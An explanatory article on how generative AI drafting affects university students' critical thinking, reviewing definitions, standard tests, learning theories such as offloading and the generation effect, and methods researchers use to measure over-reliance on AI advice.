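# Generative AI writing tools, critical thinking and over-reliance among university students

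## What critical thinking is, how it is tested, and what AI drafting changes

Generative AI text tools are chatbots and writing assistants, such as ChatGPT, that produce prose on request. Most university students now use them for coursework, and many have them draft essays and reports. Teaching staff worry about over-reliance, in which students accept AI output they should have checked, changed or rejected, or let the AI do the thinking an assignment is meant to train. Critical thinking, the ability that seems most at risk, means judging claims and arguments by analysing them, weighing evidence, drawing inferences and checking one's own reasoning. Philosophers and psychologists had argued for decades about how to define and test it before chatbots arrived, and their disagreements carry over into the research on AI.

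### One assignment, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary example, a second-year business student has to write a 1,500-word analysis of a furniture retailer whose profits have fallen for three years, ending with a recommendation to the board. The student pastes the case study and the instructions into a chatbot, reads the draft, shortens two paragraphs, replaces a few phrases that no student would write, and submits it.

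The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* gives a checklist of twelve steps in careful thinking, which people may take in any order and repeat. Eight of them are directly relevant to this assignment.

| Step | What it means here | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a difficulty | Seeing that sales held up while profits fell | Chatbot |
| Defining the problem | Deciding whether the trouble lies in costs, prices or the shops | Chatbot |
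| Dividing the problem | Treating rent, discounts and online orders separately | Chatbot |
| Formulating possible solutions | Closing shops, raising prices, moving sales online | Chatbot |
| Deciding what evidence is relevant | Picking out the figures that would tell these options apart | Chatbot |
| Judging the credibility of testimony | Asking whether the sales director's account is self-serving | Chatbot, if anyone |
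| Drawing conclusions | Working out what the figures imply for each option | Chatbot |
| Accepting a solution that the evidence supports | Standing behind one recommendation | Student, without weighing the evidence |

The student was left with copy-editing and a general sense that the draft read well. John Dewey, the American philosopher who made reflective thinking an educational goal in 1910, called accepting the first idea that comes up "uncritical thinking, the minimum of reflection".

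A classmate might start from the same draft but compare its figures with the case, find that the chatbot has ignored the cost of breaking leases, ask for the best argument against closing shops, and rewrite the recommendation. That student has weighed evidence, judged a source and reached a conclusion, although an AI wrote the first version. Drafting with AI moves the student's work from producing an argument to judging one, but a student who skips the judging could still earn the same mark as one who does it.

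### Two ways of defining it

Many test-makers and AI researchers still use a definition of critical thinking that a panel of 46 experts, about half of them philosophers, developed in 1988 and 1989 for the American Philosophical Association. *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) reports the result. Peter Facione, who led the project, used the Delphi method. He put six rounds of questions to the panel and circulated the answers without names so that no expert's reputation would sway the others.

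The panel defined critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" and named six skills at its core. In the furniture case, interpretation means working out what the accounts say. Analysis means finding the reasons behind each manager's claim, and evaluation means judging how credible and strong those reasons are. Inference means drawing a conclusion and thinking of alternatives to it. Explanation means setting out the reasoning so that the board can follow it, and self-regulation means reviewing and correcting one's own reasoning. More than 95% of the experts counted analysis, evaluation and inference as central, and more than 87% said the same of each of the other three.

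The panel also included dispositions in its definition, meaning habits of mind such as curiosity, open-mindedness and willingness to reconsider. The experts thought that a person who has the skills but doesn't use them would hardly count as a good critical thinker. Dispositions matter for AI use because a student may be able to critique a chatbot's draft but not bother the night before a deadline, and a test of skill alone would miss that.

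Many studies of AI in education work instead from Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of educational objectives that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues published in 1956. Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026), in *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, set out its six levels:

1. Knowledge: recalling terms and facts, and the ways of dealing with them.
2. Comprehension: explaining or summarising what one has learned.
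3. Application: using it.
4. Analysis: finding the elements of something and how they relate.
5. Synthesis: producing a plan or a new piece of communication.
6. Evaluation: judging.

The 2001 revision of Bloom's taxonomy renamed the levels with verbs instead of nouns and put "create" at the top, above "evaluate". Researchers commonly treat the upper levels as critical thinking, and two of them, analysis and evaluation, match skills on the Delphi list. None of the six levels corresponds to self-regulation or to the Delphi dispositions.

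Lecturers like the taxonomy because they can label an assignment by its verb. But the label describes only the task, so "Evaluate three strategies for the retailer" ranks near the top whether the student or the chatbot does the evaluating. A finding that students completed high-level tasks with AI therefore doesn't by itself show that they did high-level thinking.

### General skill or knowledge of a field

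The philosopher John McPeck argued in 1981 that there is no general thinking skill, because thinking is always about something. On his view, practice on a retailer's accounts could not build a general skill that a student would then use to judge a medical claim, so colleges should teach critical thinking within their subjects. Robert Ennis, who helped write one of the standard critical thinking tests, defended the view that critical thinking is a general skill. McPeck's critics replied that writing is also always about something, yet people teach general writing skills with some success.

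More modest versions of McPeck's position are harder to dismiss. Standards of good thinking do vary between fields; solving a differential equation and authenticating a Picasso call for different kinds of reasoning. It may also be an empirical fact that people who reason well in one area often fail to in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little evidence on what helps such skills transfer. The Delphi panel took the middle position that the skills apply across subjects but using them well often requires knowledge of the field. *In Defence of Generalisation* (2013) likewise treats the two approaches as complementary. Both sides accept that nobody can think critically about a topic they know nothing about.

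The dispute affects how to interpret the AI research. If McPeck was even partly right, a student who has a chatbot write every case analysis misses out on both knowledge of retail and practice in reasoning about it, and a general reasoning test might not show the loss. An unchanged score after a semester of heavy AI use would therefore not rule out a loss in the student's own subject.

### The standard tests

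Most of the established tests are nevertheless general. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal is the oldest and most widely used. Its five multiple-choice parts cover inference, unstated assumptions, deduction, interpretation and the strength of arguments. *Psychometric evaluation of the full and shortened versions of the WGCTA-II* (Šeboková, Ráczová and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample item. Test-takers read that children's vocabulary grows from no words at eight months to 2,562 words at six years, then decide whether certain conclusions follow. It follows that none of the children could speak at six months, but not that vocabulary grows most slowly while children learn to walk, since the statement doesn't mention walking.

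When Šeboková and her colleagues gave the test to 264 Slovak students, the total score was acceptably consistent, but the items within most of the five parts were not as consistent with each other as the test's design requires. An AI study that reports a change in only one part of this test, such as "inference", therefore deserves some suspicion.

Facione's California Critical Thinking Skills Test follows the Delphi definition. Students read short everyday scenarios and answer multiple-choice questions about them. A Chinese adaptation used in *Neural Correlates of Belief-Bias Reasoning as Predictors of Critical Thinking* has 34 items, each with four or five options and one correct answer. An evaluation item, for instance, tests whether the student can judge the credibility of a claim or the strength of an argument. *Predicting Everyday Critical Thinking* (Butler, 2024), a review of eight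 tests, reports a correlation of about 0.72 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one) between California scores and total scores on the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam. So the test reflects a great deal of general academic ability, which one semester of using or avoiding a chatbot is unlikely to change much.

The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which is no longer available, had students write their own answers before choosing from a list. *The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment and real-world outcomes* (Butler, Dwyer and colleagues, 2012) describes one of the test's 25 scenarios. A newspaper reports crimes by offenders whom a parole board released early, and a man demands that the city fire the board. Test-takers write down two questions they would want answered before deciding. A good question would be how the city's figures compare with those of similar cities. They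 then rate how useful each question on a list would be.

Those two halves measure somewhat different things, and Butler reports correlations between them of only 0.39 to 0.51. A student who edits a chatbot's draft practises recognising good points much more than producing them, and a multiple-choice test may be poor at detecting a decline in the ability to produce them.

In the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test, students get 40 minutes to read a fictitious letter to a newspaper editor and assess its arguments in writing. Of the four tests, this is the closest to a case analysis, because students have to find the faults themselves instead of choosing from a list. College-level graders agree closely on the scores, but they have to mark every essay by hand.

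All four tests show what students can do alone only if they take them without help. *Watson-Glaser III Critical Thinking Appraisal User's Guide and Technical Manual* (Watson and Glaser, 2018) says that people may take the current version online without supervision because the software draws 40 items at random from a large bank. This protects against leaked questions but does not stop test-takers from using a chatbot in another window.

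### What self-ratings measure

Surveys of AI use often have students rate themselves instead of testing them. The California Critical Thinking Dispositions Inventory is a well-developed instrument of this type, with 75 statements to agree or disagree with, along the lines of "changing your mind is a sign of weakness". The answers show how students see their own habits, or how they want to appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking* notes that the favoured answer is often easy to guess, and that even honest people may not know their own thinking style.

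Facione compared the inventory with the California skills test in almost 8,000 American students and found only a weak correlation. This is probably partly because being willing to think is different from being able to. Whatever the reason, heavy AI users' ratings of their own critical thinking, high or low, are no substitute for test scores.

### Three questions that reports often merge

Public discussion of AI and critical thinking tends to conflate three questions: whether the submitted work is better, whether the student thought while making it, and whether the student is better or worse at thinking afterwards.

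When graders mark a student's work, they measure assisted performance, the quality of what the student produces while the AI is available. To study whether the student was thinking, researchers need some record of the process, such as chat logs or the student's own account given while working. Unaided performance is what the student can do later without the AI.

For a long time, universities could assume that, barring plagiarism, a student who handed in a good case analysis had probably done some thinking and could probably do it again. The Delphi panel had made this link between good work and good thinking a condition of fair testing. According to Facione's full report, the experts wanted assessments in which students reach right answers through good thinking, and they rejected any item on which poor thinking leads to the right answer. Chatbots can now complete almost any written assignment,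 so unsupervised coursework no longer meets that condition.

The study by Adewumi and colleagues shows how easily the questions are confused. They had 36 master's students at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden prompt a chatbot for an argument and then write at least 300 words against it without AI. Other students, a teacher and six AI models graded the texts for focus, logic, content, style, correctness and references. The grades cover 35 texts, excluding one that the teacher identified as largely AI-written and whose author admitted it. The researchers concluded that the counterarguments contained logic, which they call a key component of critical thinking. The exercise is sensible, and the students very likely did have to think. But the grades describe only the texts. With no comparison class and no test before or after, the study cannot show that anyone's critical thinking improved.

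### Reading the numbers

A gain of five points means little to someone who does not know the test, so researchers divide differences by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. *Supplement to the Test/Manual Entitled the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test* (Ennis, 2005) reports that 977 first-year students at a Midwestern university took a year-long course in critical thinking and writing, and their average rose from 7.5 to 12.8. The SD at the start was 5.3, so the gain of 5.3 points equals 1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain that size lifts a student from the middle of the starting group to above about 84% of it. A gain of 0.2 SD lifts the same student above about 58%. The size of an SD depends on the group. Among some history students in the same supplement it was 8.6, so a gain of 5.3 points would be only 0.6 SD.

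It is unclear whether the course caused the gain, because the students had also spent a year at university and had seen the test before. When 387 of them took it again as seniors, long after the course, they averaged 16.0, so something besides the course may have been raising scores. Scores can also fall for no obvious reason. A group of 23 history students who received no critical thinking instruction dropped from 11.1 to 8.5.

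Students who choose to draft with a chatbot may be busier, weaker at writing or more confident with technology than other students. If they later reason worse, the difference may have existed before they used the chatbot. A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning students to conditions by chance. With enough students, random assignment evens out such differences, including those nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later gap to the AI. However, randomisation does not change what the outcome measures. If researchers grade essays that students wrote with AI, they are still measuring assisted performance.

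Students who draft with AI can improve on an unaided test and still score below a comparison group. Suppose two randomly assigned classes both start a semester at 50 points on a supervised test. The class that drafts with AI finishes at 52 and the other at 56. The AI class improved by two points but missed four more that practice would have given it. A newspaper might well report that AI made these students worse at thinking, but to show that they had lost an ability, researchers would need to find scores below 50.

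## Why drafting with AI could weaken thinking, and why it could help

In the invented example of the two classes, the students who drafted with AI finished four points behind the others. Psychologists can explain this result, but they could explain the opposite almost as well, so each explanation is useful only if it comes with a prediction that could turn out wrong.

### Handing over the mental work

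The most common worry starts from cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside aid. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. A student who has a chatbot write a case analysis hands over far more mental work. Offloading can still be a sensible choice, unlike cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or deliberation.

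*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) describes the harm in two steps: people who use generative AI put in less mental effort, including less monitoring of their own thinking, and this leaves them with weaker knowledge and skills. The harm may not follow if students spend the saved effort on checking the draft, or if the work they skipped would have taught them very little, as with formatting a reference list.

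Laboratory studies of memory give the second step some support. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), 172 students copied arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. They could see either the original or their own copy, but not both at once, so they could either memorise several pictures at a time or keep switching back to look. For half of the students, the original appeared only after a two-second wait. These students looked back less often and copied less well, but they remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test at the end.

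In a second experiment, offloading still hurt memory when people knew that a test was coming. But in a third, the researchers forced some participants to offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test made up for almost all of the loss.

Remembering where pictures go is very different from judging an argument, but the third experiment suggests a way to test the worry about chatbots. If students who draft with AI and expect a supervised exam do as well on it as students who draft alone, then offloading is not harmful in itself, and the problem is working without intending to learn. Many students do write coursework this way, aiming only to meet the deadline. Habit may make this worse. According to *Get the unbalance right*, people tend to offload more than they need to, and even more if they were previously allowed to offload.

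### Producing an answer and reading one

A second argument is about what makes memories last. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011), the standard chapter on "desirable difficulties", describes conditions that slow people down while they practise but help them remember and apply the material later. *Introducing desirable difficulties into practice and instruction* (Bjork and Bjork, 2023) lists varied study conditions, mixed topics, spaced sessions, and tests in place of rereading. Chatbots make practice very smooth, but teachers who judge methods by how smoothly practice goes will tend to choose the wrong ones.

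The difficulty most relevant to drafting is generation. People remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In a typical experiment, participants study pairs of words, some complete and some with the vowels missing from the second word, which they have to work out. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) cites a pooled analysis of 86 studies in which generating had an average advantage of 0.40 SD over reading.

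That figure probably overstates what an essay writer loses. Grudzien and Unsworth (2025), in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, point out that the advantage of generating over reading is about 0.50 SD when the same people do both, but only 0.28 SD when separate groups do each. People who do both may pay less attention to the items they only have to read. A student who drafts everything with a chatbot is more like a member of a reading-only group, so the smaller figure is the better guide, though it too comes mostly from simple materials such as words and short sentences.

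It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from effort. Grudzien and Unsworth measured participants' pupils, which widen when people concentrate. Participants concentrated harder when generating answers, but this accounted for only part of their better memory. In an early study they describe, making the puzzles harder did not make the answers more memorable. So a lecturer can't assume that students learn more from an assignment just because it takes more effort.

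*Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning* reports that the generation effect grows as the delay before the test gets longer. If AI drafting harms students by depriving them of this effect, those who drafted with AI should fall further behind over the following weeks. A gap that closed by the end of term would be evidence against this explanation.

### Writing as thinking, and the trouble with fluent text

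Many lecturers make a stronger claim, that people work out what they think by writing it down. *Beyond Detection* (2026) argues that students who bypass the struggle of writing give up the reflection that sharpens thinking. In the furniture case, a student might type "the company should close its ten weakest shops because" and be unable to finish the sentence because they don't know what it would cost to break the leases. They go back to the accounts, and perhaps change the recommendation. A chatbot would have finished the sentence plausibly, and the student would never have noticed what they didn't know.

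Educators call assignments meant to work like this "writing-to-learn". The claim is plausible, but the benefit of writing is easy to confuse with the benefit of spending hours on a subject. To separate them, researchers could have one group write an analysis of a case while another spends the same time reading about and discussing it, then give both groups a new case to analyse without help. If the groups did equally well, drafting would have no advantage over reading and discussion, and handing it to a chatbot would matter only if students spent the time on something less useful.

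Fluent text may also create a false sense of understanding. Students who find an explanation easy to follow may think they could have written it themselves, and so stop studying too early or not check the draft. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) lists this "illusion of mastery" as one of three reasons for concern, along with AI's confident factual errors and reduced effort.

If the illusion is real, students who have worked with AI should overestimate their unaided ability more than other students do. The evidence for this is weak so far. Lira and colleagues looked for the illusion in three experiments on cover letters and did not find it. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites a study in which frequent use raised university students' confidence and their dependence on the technology. That higher confidence is an illusion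 only if the students' ability did not rise with it.

### Learning from a good draft

Drafting with AI could help students because people learn a great deal from examples. Advice such as "use as few words as needed" is little help to a student who believes that every word is needed. Seeing their own paragraph at half the length immediately shows them that it can be shorter. Lira and colleagues argue that AI is unusually good at teaching by example because it can produce one fitted to the learner's own text within seconds. In one of their experiments, people who only looked at an AI-rewritten letter improved as much as those who practised with the tool.

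Cognitive load theory explains why examples should help beginners most. According to Chen and colleagues, people can handle only a few new pieces of information at a time. To solve 2*x* + 5 = 3, a beginner must keep track of a dozen or more connected elements, while an expert recognises the equation and its solution as a single familiar item. Searching for a complex solution on their own uses up the capacity beginners need for learning. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which primary school pupils learned to read a bus timetable. Pupils who only studied worked examples did better than those who studied an example and then solved a problem.

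This seems to contradict the generation effect. Chen and colleagues reconcile the two by arguing that added difficulty helps with simple material and hurts with complex material, and that what counts as complex depends on how much the learner already knows. A student facing a first case analysis has to deal with accounts, leases, managers' conflicting stories and an unfamiliar type of document, and could well learn more from a good sample than from starting with a blank page. A final-year student who has written ten such analyses may only lose useful practice by using the same sample. If beginners gained no more from AI drafts than advanced students did, that would be evidence against this explanation.

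However, students have to study an example to learn from it. *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Radtke and Rummel in which novice writers often revised AI-produced texts only superficially, and with less mental effort than they put into their own drafts. Novices, who have the most to learn from a good draft, may therefore be inclined to skim it.

A finished text also leaves out much of the thinking behind it. Lira and colleagues make this point about mathematics and programming, where the final answer often doesn't show how anyone reached it. Similarly, a business recommendation shows what a clear argument looks like, but usually leaves out the options that a careful analyst considered and rejected. Students may therefore learn more about style and structure from AI drafts than about judgement.

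### Time for reading, and explanations on demand

Drafting with AI may give students more time to read. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, and randomly chose who could use AI. Students without AI spent 53.4% of their time writing and 44.5% reading and searching. Access to AI cut the writing share by 5.3 percentage points and raised the reading and searching share by 4.4. Sessions averaged about 33 minutes, so the shift was less than two minutes.

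Students in the laboratory also had little else to do with the time they saved. As Contractor and Reyes acknowledge, many students use AI in ordinary coursework to save time, which they may then spend on another course or outside their studies. If students' total study time falls by more than their reading time rises, this argument for AI fails.

Explanations on demand could help even when study time stays the same. A student who doesn't know what a break clause is can ask, get an answer immediately, and understand the next three pages of the case. This was the most common use in Contractor and Reyes' experiment, where 56% of the students with access asked for explanations of concepts. If such explanations teach students something, rather than only making the reading more pleasant, students who get them should do better than others on a later test without AI.

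### Effort, and how much each hour teaches

Lira and colleagues offer a framework that allows for both possibilities. In it, the skill people gain depends on their effort and their learning rate, which is how much they learn from a given amount of effort. AI may reduce effort while improving the learning rate, for instance by supplying better examples, so people could gain either more or less skill overall.

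An invented example shows how this works. It measures effort in hours, although effort also depends on how hard people concentrate, and it simplifies the framework by multiplying those hours by the learning per hour.

| How the student works | Hours | Learning per hour | Total learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writes the analysis alone | 10 | 10 points | 100 points |
| Compares an AI draft with the case, then writes a new version | 7 | 15 points | 105 points |
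| Asks for a few explanations, then lightly edits an AI draft | 7 | 12 points | 84 points |

Both AI users cut their effort by 30%, so each has to learn about 43% more per hour to match the student who works alone. The first learns slightly more than that student overall, and the second learns less, despite learning more per hour. The totals can also differ by skill. A student who spends seven hours working with good drafts might learn more about structuring a report but less about finding the flaw in a manager's argument.

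Contractor and Reyes' model adds a reason why effort might fall further than expected. In it, a student divides effort between research and writing, and both produce knowledge. Using AI as a tutor makes research more productive, so the student does more of it. But a student who delegates the essay to AI has less reason to do research, because knowing more no longer improves the graded essay. Delegation therefore reduces research as well as writing, and it also reduces the benefit of having an AI tutor. If the model is right, students who let AI write their essays probably won't spend the time they save on reading.

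### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect AI to improve the essays students hand in, so better coursework cannot settle the argument. They disagree about how well students will work without AI afterward. If lost effort matters most, students who drafted with AI should do worse than comparable students on unaided work, and the generation effect implies that the gap should grow with time. If better examples and explanations matter most, the students who used AI should do better and keep at least part of their lead after a week or a month.

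How students use AI should matter too. They can use it for augmentation, where it explains, asks questions or gives feedback while they do the work, or for automation, where it produces the work. Almost everyone in this debate expects augmentation users to learn more. The main disagreement is over whether automation users learn anything from the text they receive. In Contractor and Reyes' model, an AI-written essay improves the submission but adds nothing to the student's knowledge. In Lira and colleagues' account, students could learn from an essay they didn't write if they read it with some care.

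Students usually choose their own type of use, so the two groups may differ from the start. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, the automation users began with higher scores on the topic than the augmentation users. For a fair test, researchers would need to randomly assign how students use the AI, as well as whether they have it.

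## How over-reliance on AI text is measured

To test these predictions, researchers have to distinguish students who judge a chatbot's output from students who merely accept it, even though both may hand in the same essay. They have planted errors in the AI's advice, compared people's answers before and after seeing the advice, recorded chats and keystrokes, analysed the finished text, and asked students about their habits. They often call the resulting scores "over-reliance", but the scores measure different things, so the same student can look careless on one and careful on another.

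### Planted errors

The most direct method is to give people AI advice that the researchers know to be wrong and count how often they accept it:

Over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice shown

Over-reliance can be measured as the share of wrong AI advice that people accept, so a student who accepts three of four planted errors scores 75%. Researchers usually also record under-reliance, the share of right advice that people reject, because a student who rejected everything would score a perfect 0% for over-reliance. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) measured both in 50 undergraduates on computing courses. The students solved 14 programming problems with a chatbot whose suggestions were wrong for six of them.

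Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used planted errors to study cognitive surrender, a term they introduced. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample, and registered their predictions in advance. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

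People with access to the AI could choose whether to consult a ChatGPT assistant on each question. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

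The table shows how many questions people answered correctly. In the second and third experiments, the figure without AI is based on one question per person.

| Experiment and condition | Without AI | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0%* | 20.4%* |
| 2, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3%* | 12.1%* |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
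| 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

*Only people who consulted the AI at least twice.

Access to the AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77.0%, against 65.3% for people without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every question and were about as sure of themselves when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

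Time pressure lowered accuracy with and without AI, but there was no reliable evidence that it made people worse at telling good advice from bad. For people who used the AI and got right answers from it, the AI more than offset the effect of the time limit. They answered 71.3% of questions correctly with 30 seconds for each, compared with 46.9% for people who had no AI and no time limit.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct advice, so they had not simply become more suspicious of it. Payment and feedback always came together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Students doing coursework have grades as an incentive, but they usually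 wait weeks for feedback.

Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to do so.

The experiments used reasoning puzzles rather than essays, and each puzzle has one right answer that a careful person can check in a minute or two. A draft analysis of the furniture retailer contains dozens of claims. A student can check some only against the accounts, and others are matters of judgement. The experiments make it plausible that students accept errors in AI drafts, but they don't show how many.

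### What planted errors can miss

Shaw and Nave counted a response as cognitive surrender whenever someone consulted the AI and then gave its wrong answer. This happened in 73.2% of the cases where people consulted the AI and it was wrong. But they could not see whether people had scrutinised the answer first. The planted errors were also mistakes that people tend to make anyway. Participants without AI got 54.2% of the questions wrong in the first experiment, so many who followed a wrong answer might have given it on their own. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% when the AI was wrong, is a better measure of the harm. Because this drop of about 14 percentage points includes questions on which people never consulted the AI, the harm to those who did was probably greater.

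Some people would have given no answer at all, but Shaw and Nave did not measure this, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

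In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, people with AI answered 10% of the questions correctly and had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, while people without it answered 28% correctly and had an average confidence of 30. Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

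In coursework, the closest students come to saying "I don't know" is leaving out a claim they cannot support. A chatbot can fill that gap with a confident sentence. A planted-error score does not show whether a student who accepts an error would have made the same mistake alone or written nothing.

The score also depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students tend to catch errors that are easy to verify, such as invented references, and miss subtler ones, such as flawed reasoning. Researchers could therefore find much less over-reliance in a class if they plant fake citations than if they plant flawed reasoning.

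*Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* (Dang and Nguyen, 2025) reports on coursework in which 211 students at a British business school had to identify the errors in ChatGPT's answers to an econometrics question. The paper mostly gives the success rate as 20%, though in one place it says that 20% failed. The exercise measured whether students could find errors when told to look, but not whether they would look unprompted, which is closer to the dispositions in the Delphi definition of critical thinking.

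According to AfroTech, Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, hid the word "Madagascar" in white type in an essay question about the Industrial Revolution. Students who pasted the question into a chatbot and submitted the result unread handed in essays that mentioned Madagascar. Gibson says 32 of 35 students failed part of their midterm as a result. This trap is good at catching students who don't read what they submit, but it would miss a student who deleted the stray word and kept everything else, even though that student relied on AI just as much.

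### Answers before and after advice

To separate people's own mistakes from those the AI caused, researchers can ask for an answer, show the advice and then ask again. When the answer is a number, they calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a student estimates that closing shops would save a retailer £2 million a year. The chatbot's estimate is £6 million, and the student then settles on £5 million. The weight of advice is (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 0.75. A score of 0 means the student ignored the chatbot, and 1 means they adopted its figure.

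The weight of advice does not measure whether the advice was good. If the chatbot's figure of £6 million is correct, a score of 0.75 is too low, and if the student's first estimate of £2 million is correct, the student should have ignored the chatbot. The formula also cannot be used when the first answer equals the advice, because it would divide by zero. A class average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the chatbot's figure, or that half the class copied it and the other half ignored it.

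Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of scores for questions with right and wrong answers. Both use only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ:

Relative AI reliance = times a person switched from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ times their first answer was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = times a person kept a right answer despite wrong advice ÷ times their first answer was right and the advice was wrong

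Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice, because when the two agree, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Someone who always switched to right advice and kept a right answer when the advice was wrong would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The researchers define over-reliance as giving up a right answer for wrong advice, so its rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

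Relative self-reliance can give a very different result from the planted-error formula. For example, a student might receive ten pieces of wrong advice after making the same mistake in six first answers and getting the other four right. If the student keeps the six mistakes and changes one right answer to match the advice, the planted-error formula counts seven acceptances out of ten, or 70% over-reliance. Relative self-reliance is three out of four, because the student kept three of the four right answers, so over-reliance is 25%.

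Schemmer and colleagues tested the scores with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants kept 71.9% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, but adopted only 29.6% of its corrections when they were wrong themselves. They were therefore more likely to reject a correction than to give up a right answer. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its judgment, people adopted 38.9% of its corrections, with no significant change in how well they resisted its errors. Counting only how often people agreed with the AI would not have distinguished between those two results.

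Shaw and Nave's participants were much more willing to follow the AI than Schemmer's. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that Schemmer's participants had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. Asking for a first answer makes people think, so this method may reduce the reliance it is meant to measure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) presents asking for a first answer as an advantage, because it assumes that people don't depend on the AI alone. That assumption doesn't hold for a student who pastes an assignment into a chatbot before thinking about it.

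Students may also have no first answer to record. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, noting that students often consult AI as their main source while still learning the material. Researchers could ask students for a rough outline before they open the chatbot, but that would change how they usually work.

Before-and-after scores are also too noisy to judge individuals, although averages over a hundred people are much steadier. Each participant in the hotel experiment saw 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong about eight. People were right a little over half of the time on their own, so each person's relative self-reliance was calculated from about four reviews where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Changing their mind on one of those reviews would have shifted the score by about 25 percentage points.

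### Chat logs, keystrokes and pasted text

Researchers can use chat logs to observe how students work without asking them for a first answer. Zheng and colleagues collected 315 conversations in which 182 students at Johns Hopkins University used ChatGPT during science, mathematics and economics quizzes in autumn 2023. They coded each conversation with four yes-or-no questions: whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed its approach, and whether the student's final answer was right. They classed reliance as appropriate when all four answers were yes.

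That label is generous, because a student who copied a correct answer without understanding it would also get four yeses. Zheng and colleagues checked for copying by comparing students' prompts with the quiz questions and found little similarity on average, but a student can rephrase a question and still copy the answer. The study found low reliance overall, but this is weak evidence about students today because ChatGPT was new to most of the participants.

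For essays, researchers often sort prompts by what the student asked for. Contractor and Reyes, for instance, used chat logs to separate automation users from augmentation users. *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes* (Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues, 2026) covers Boston University students whose instructors taught them to use ChatGPT and let them use it to write up to half of each major assignment. The students marked in blue any text they copied word for word from ChatGPT. In the chat logs of 34 students, they asked ChatGPT to write something in 18.6% of prompts. Across 50 papers, 8.2% of the text was marked blue.

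Counting prompts can be a poor way to measure how much of the work ChatGPT did. A student could send nine questions about break clauses and then type "write the analysis". Only 10% of the prompts would be requests for writing, but ChatGPT would have written the whole essay. Madsen Hardy and colleagues also warn that the wording of a prompt doesn't establish its purpose. They code "Explain the most important concepts in this text" as a request for understanding, although the student may paste the explanation into the paper.

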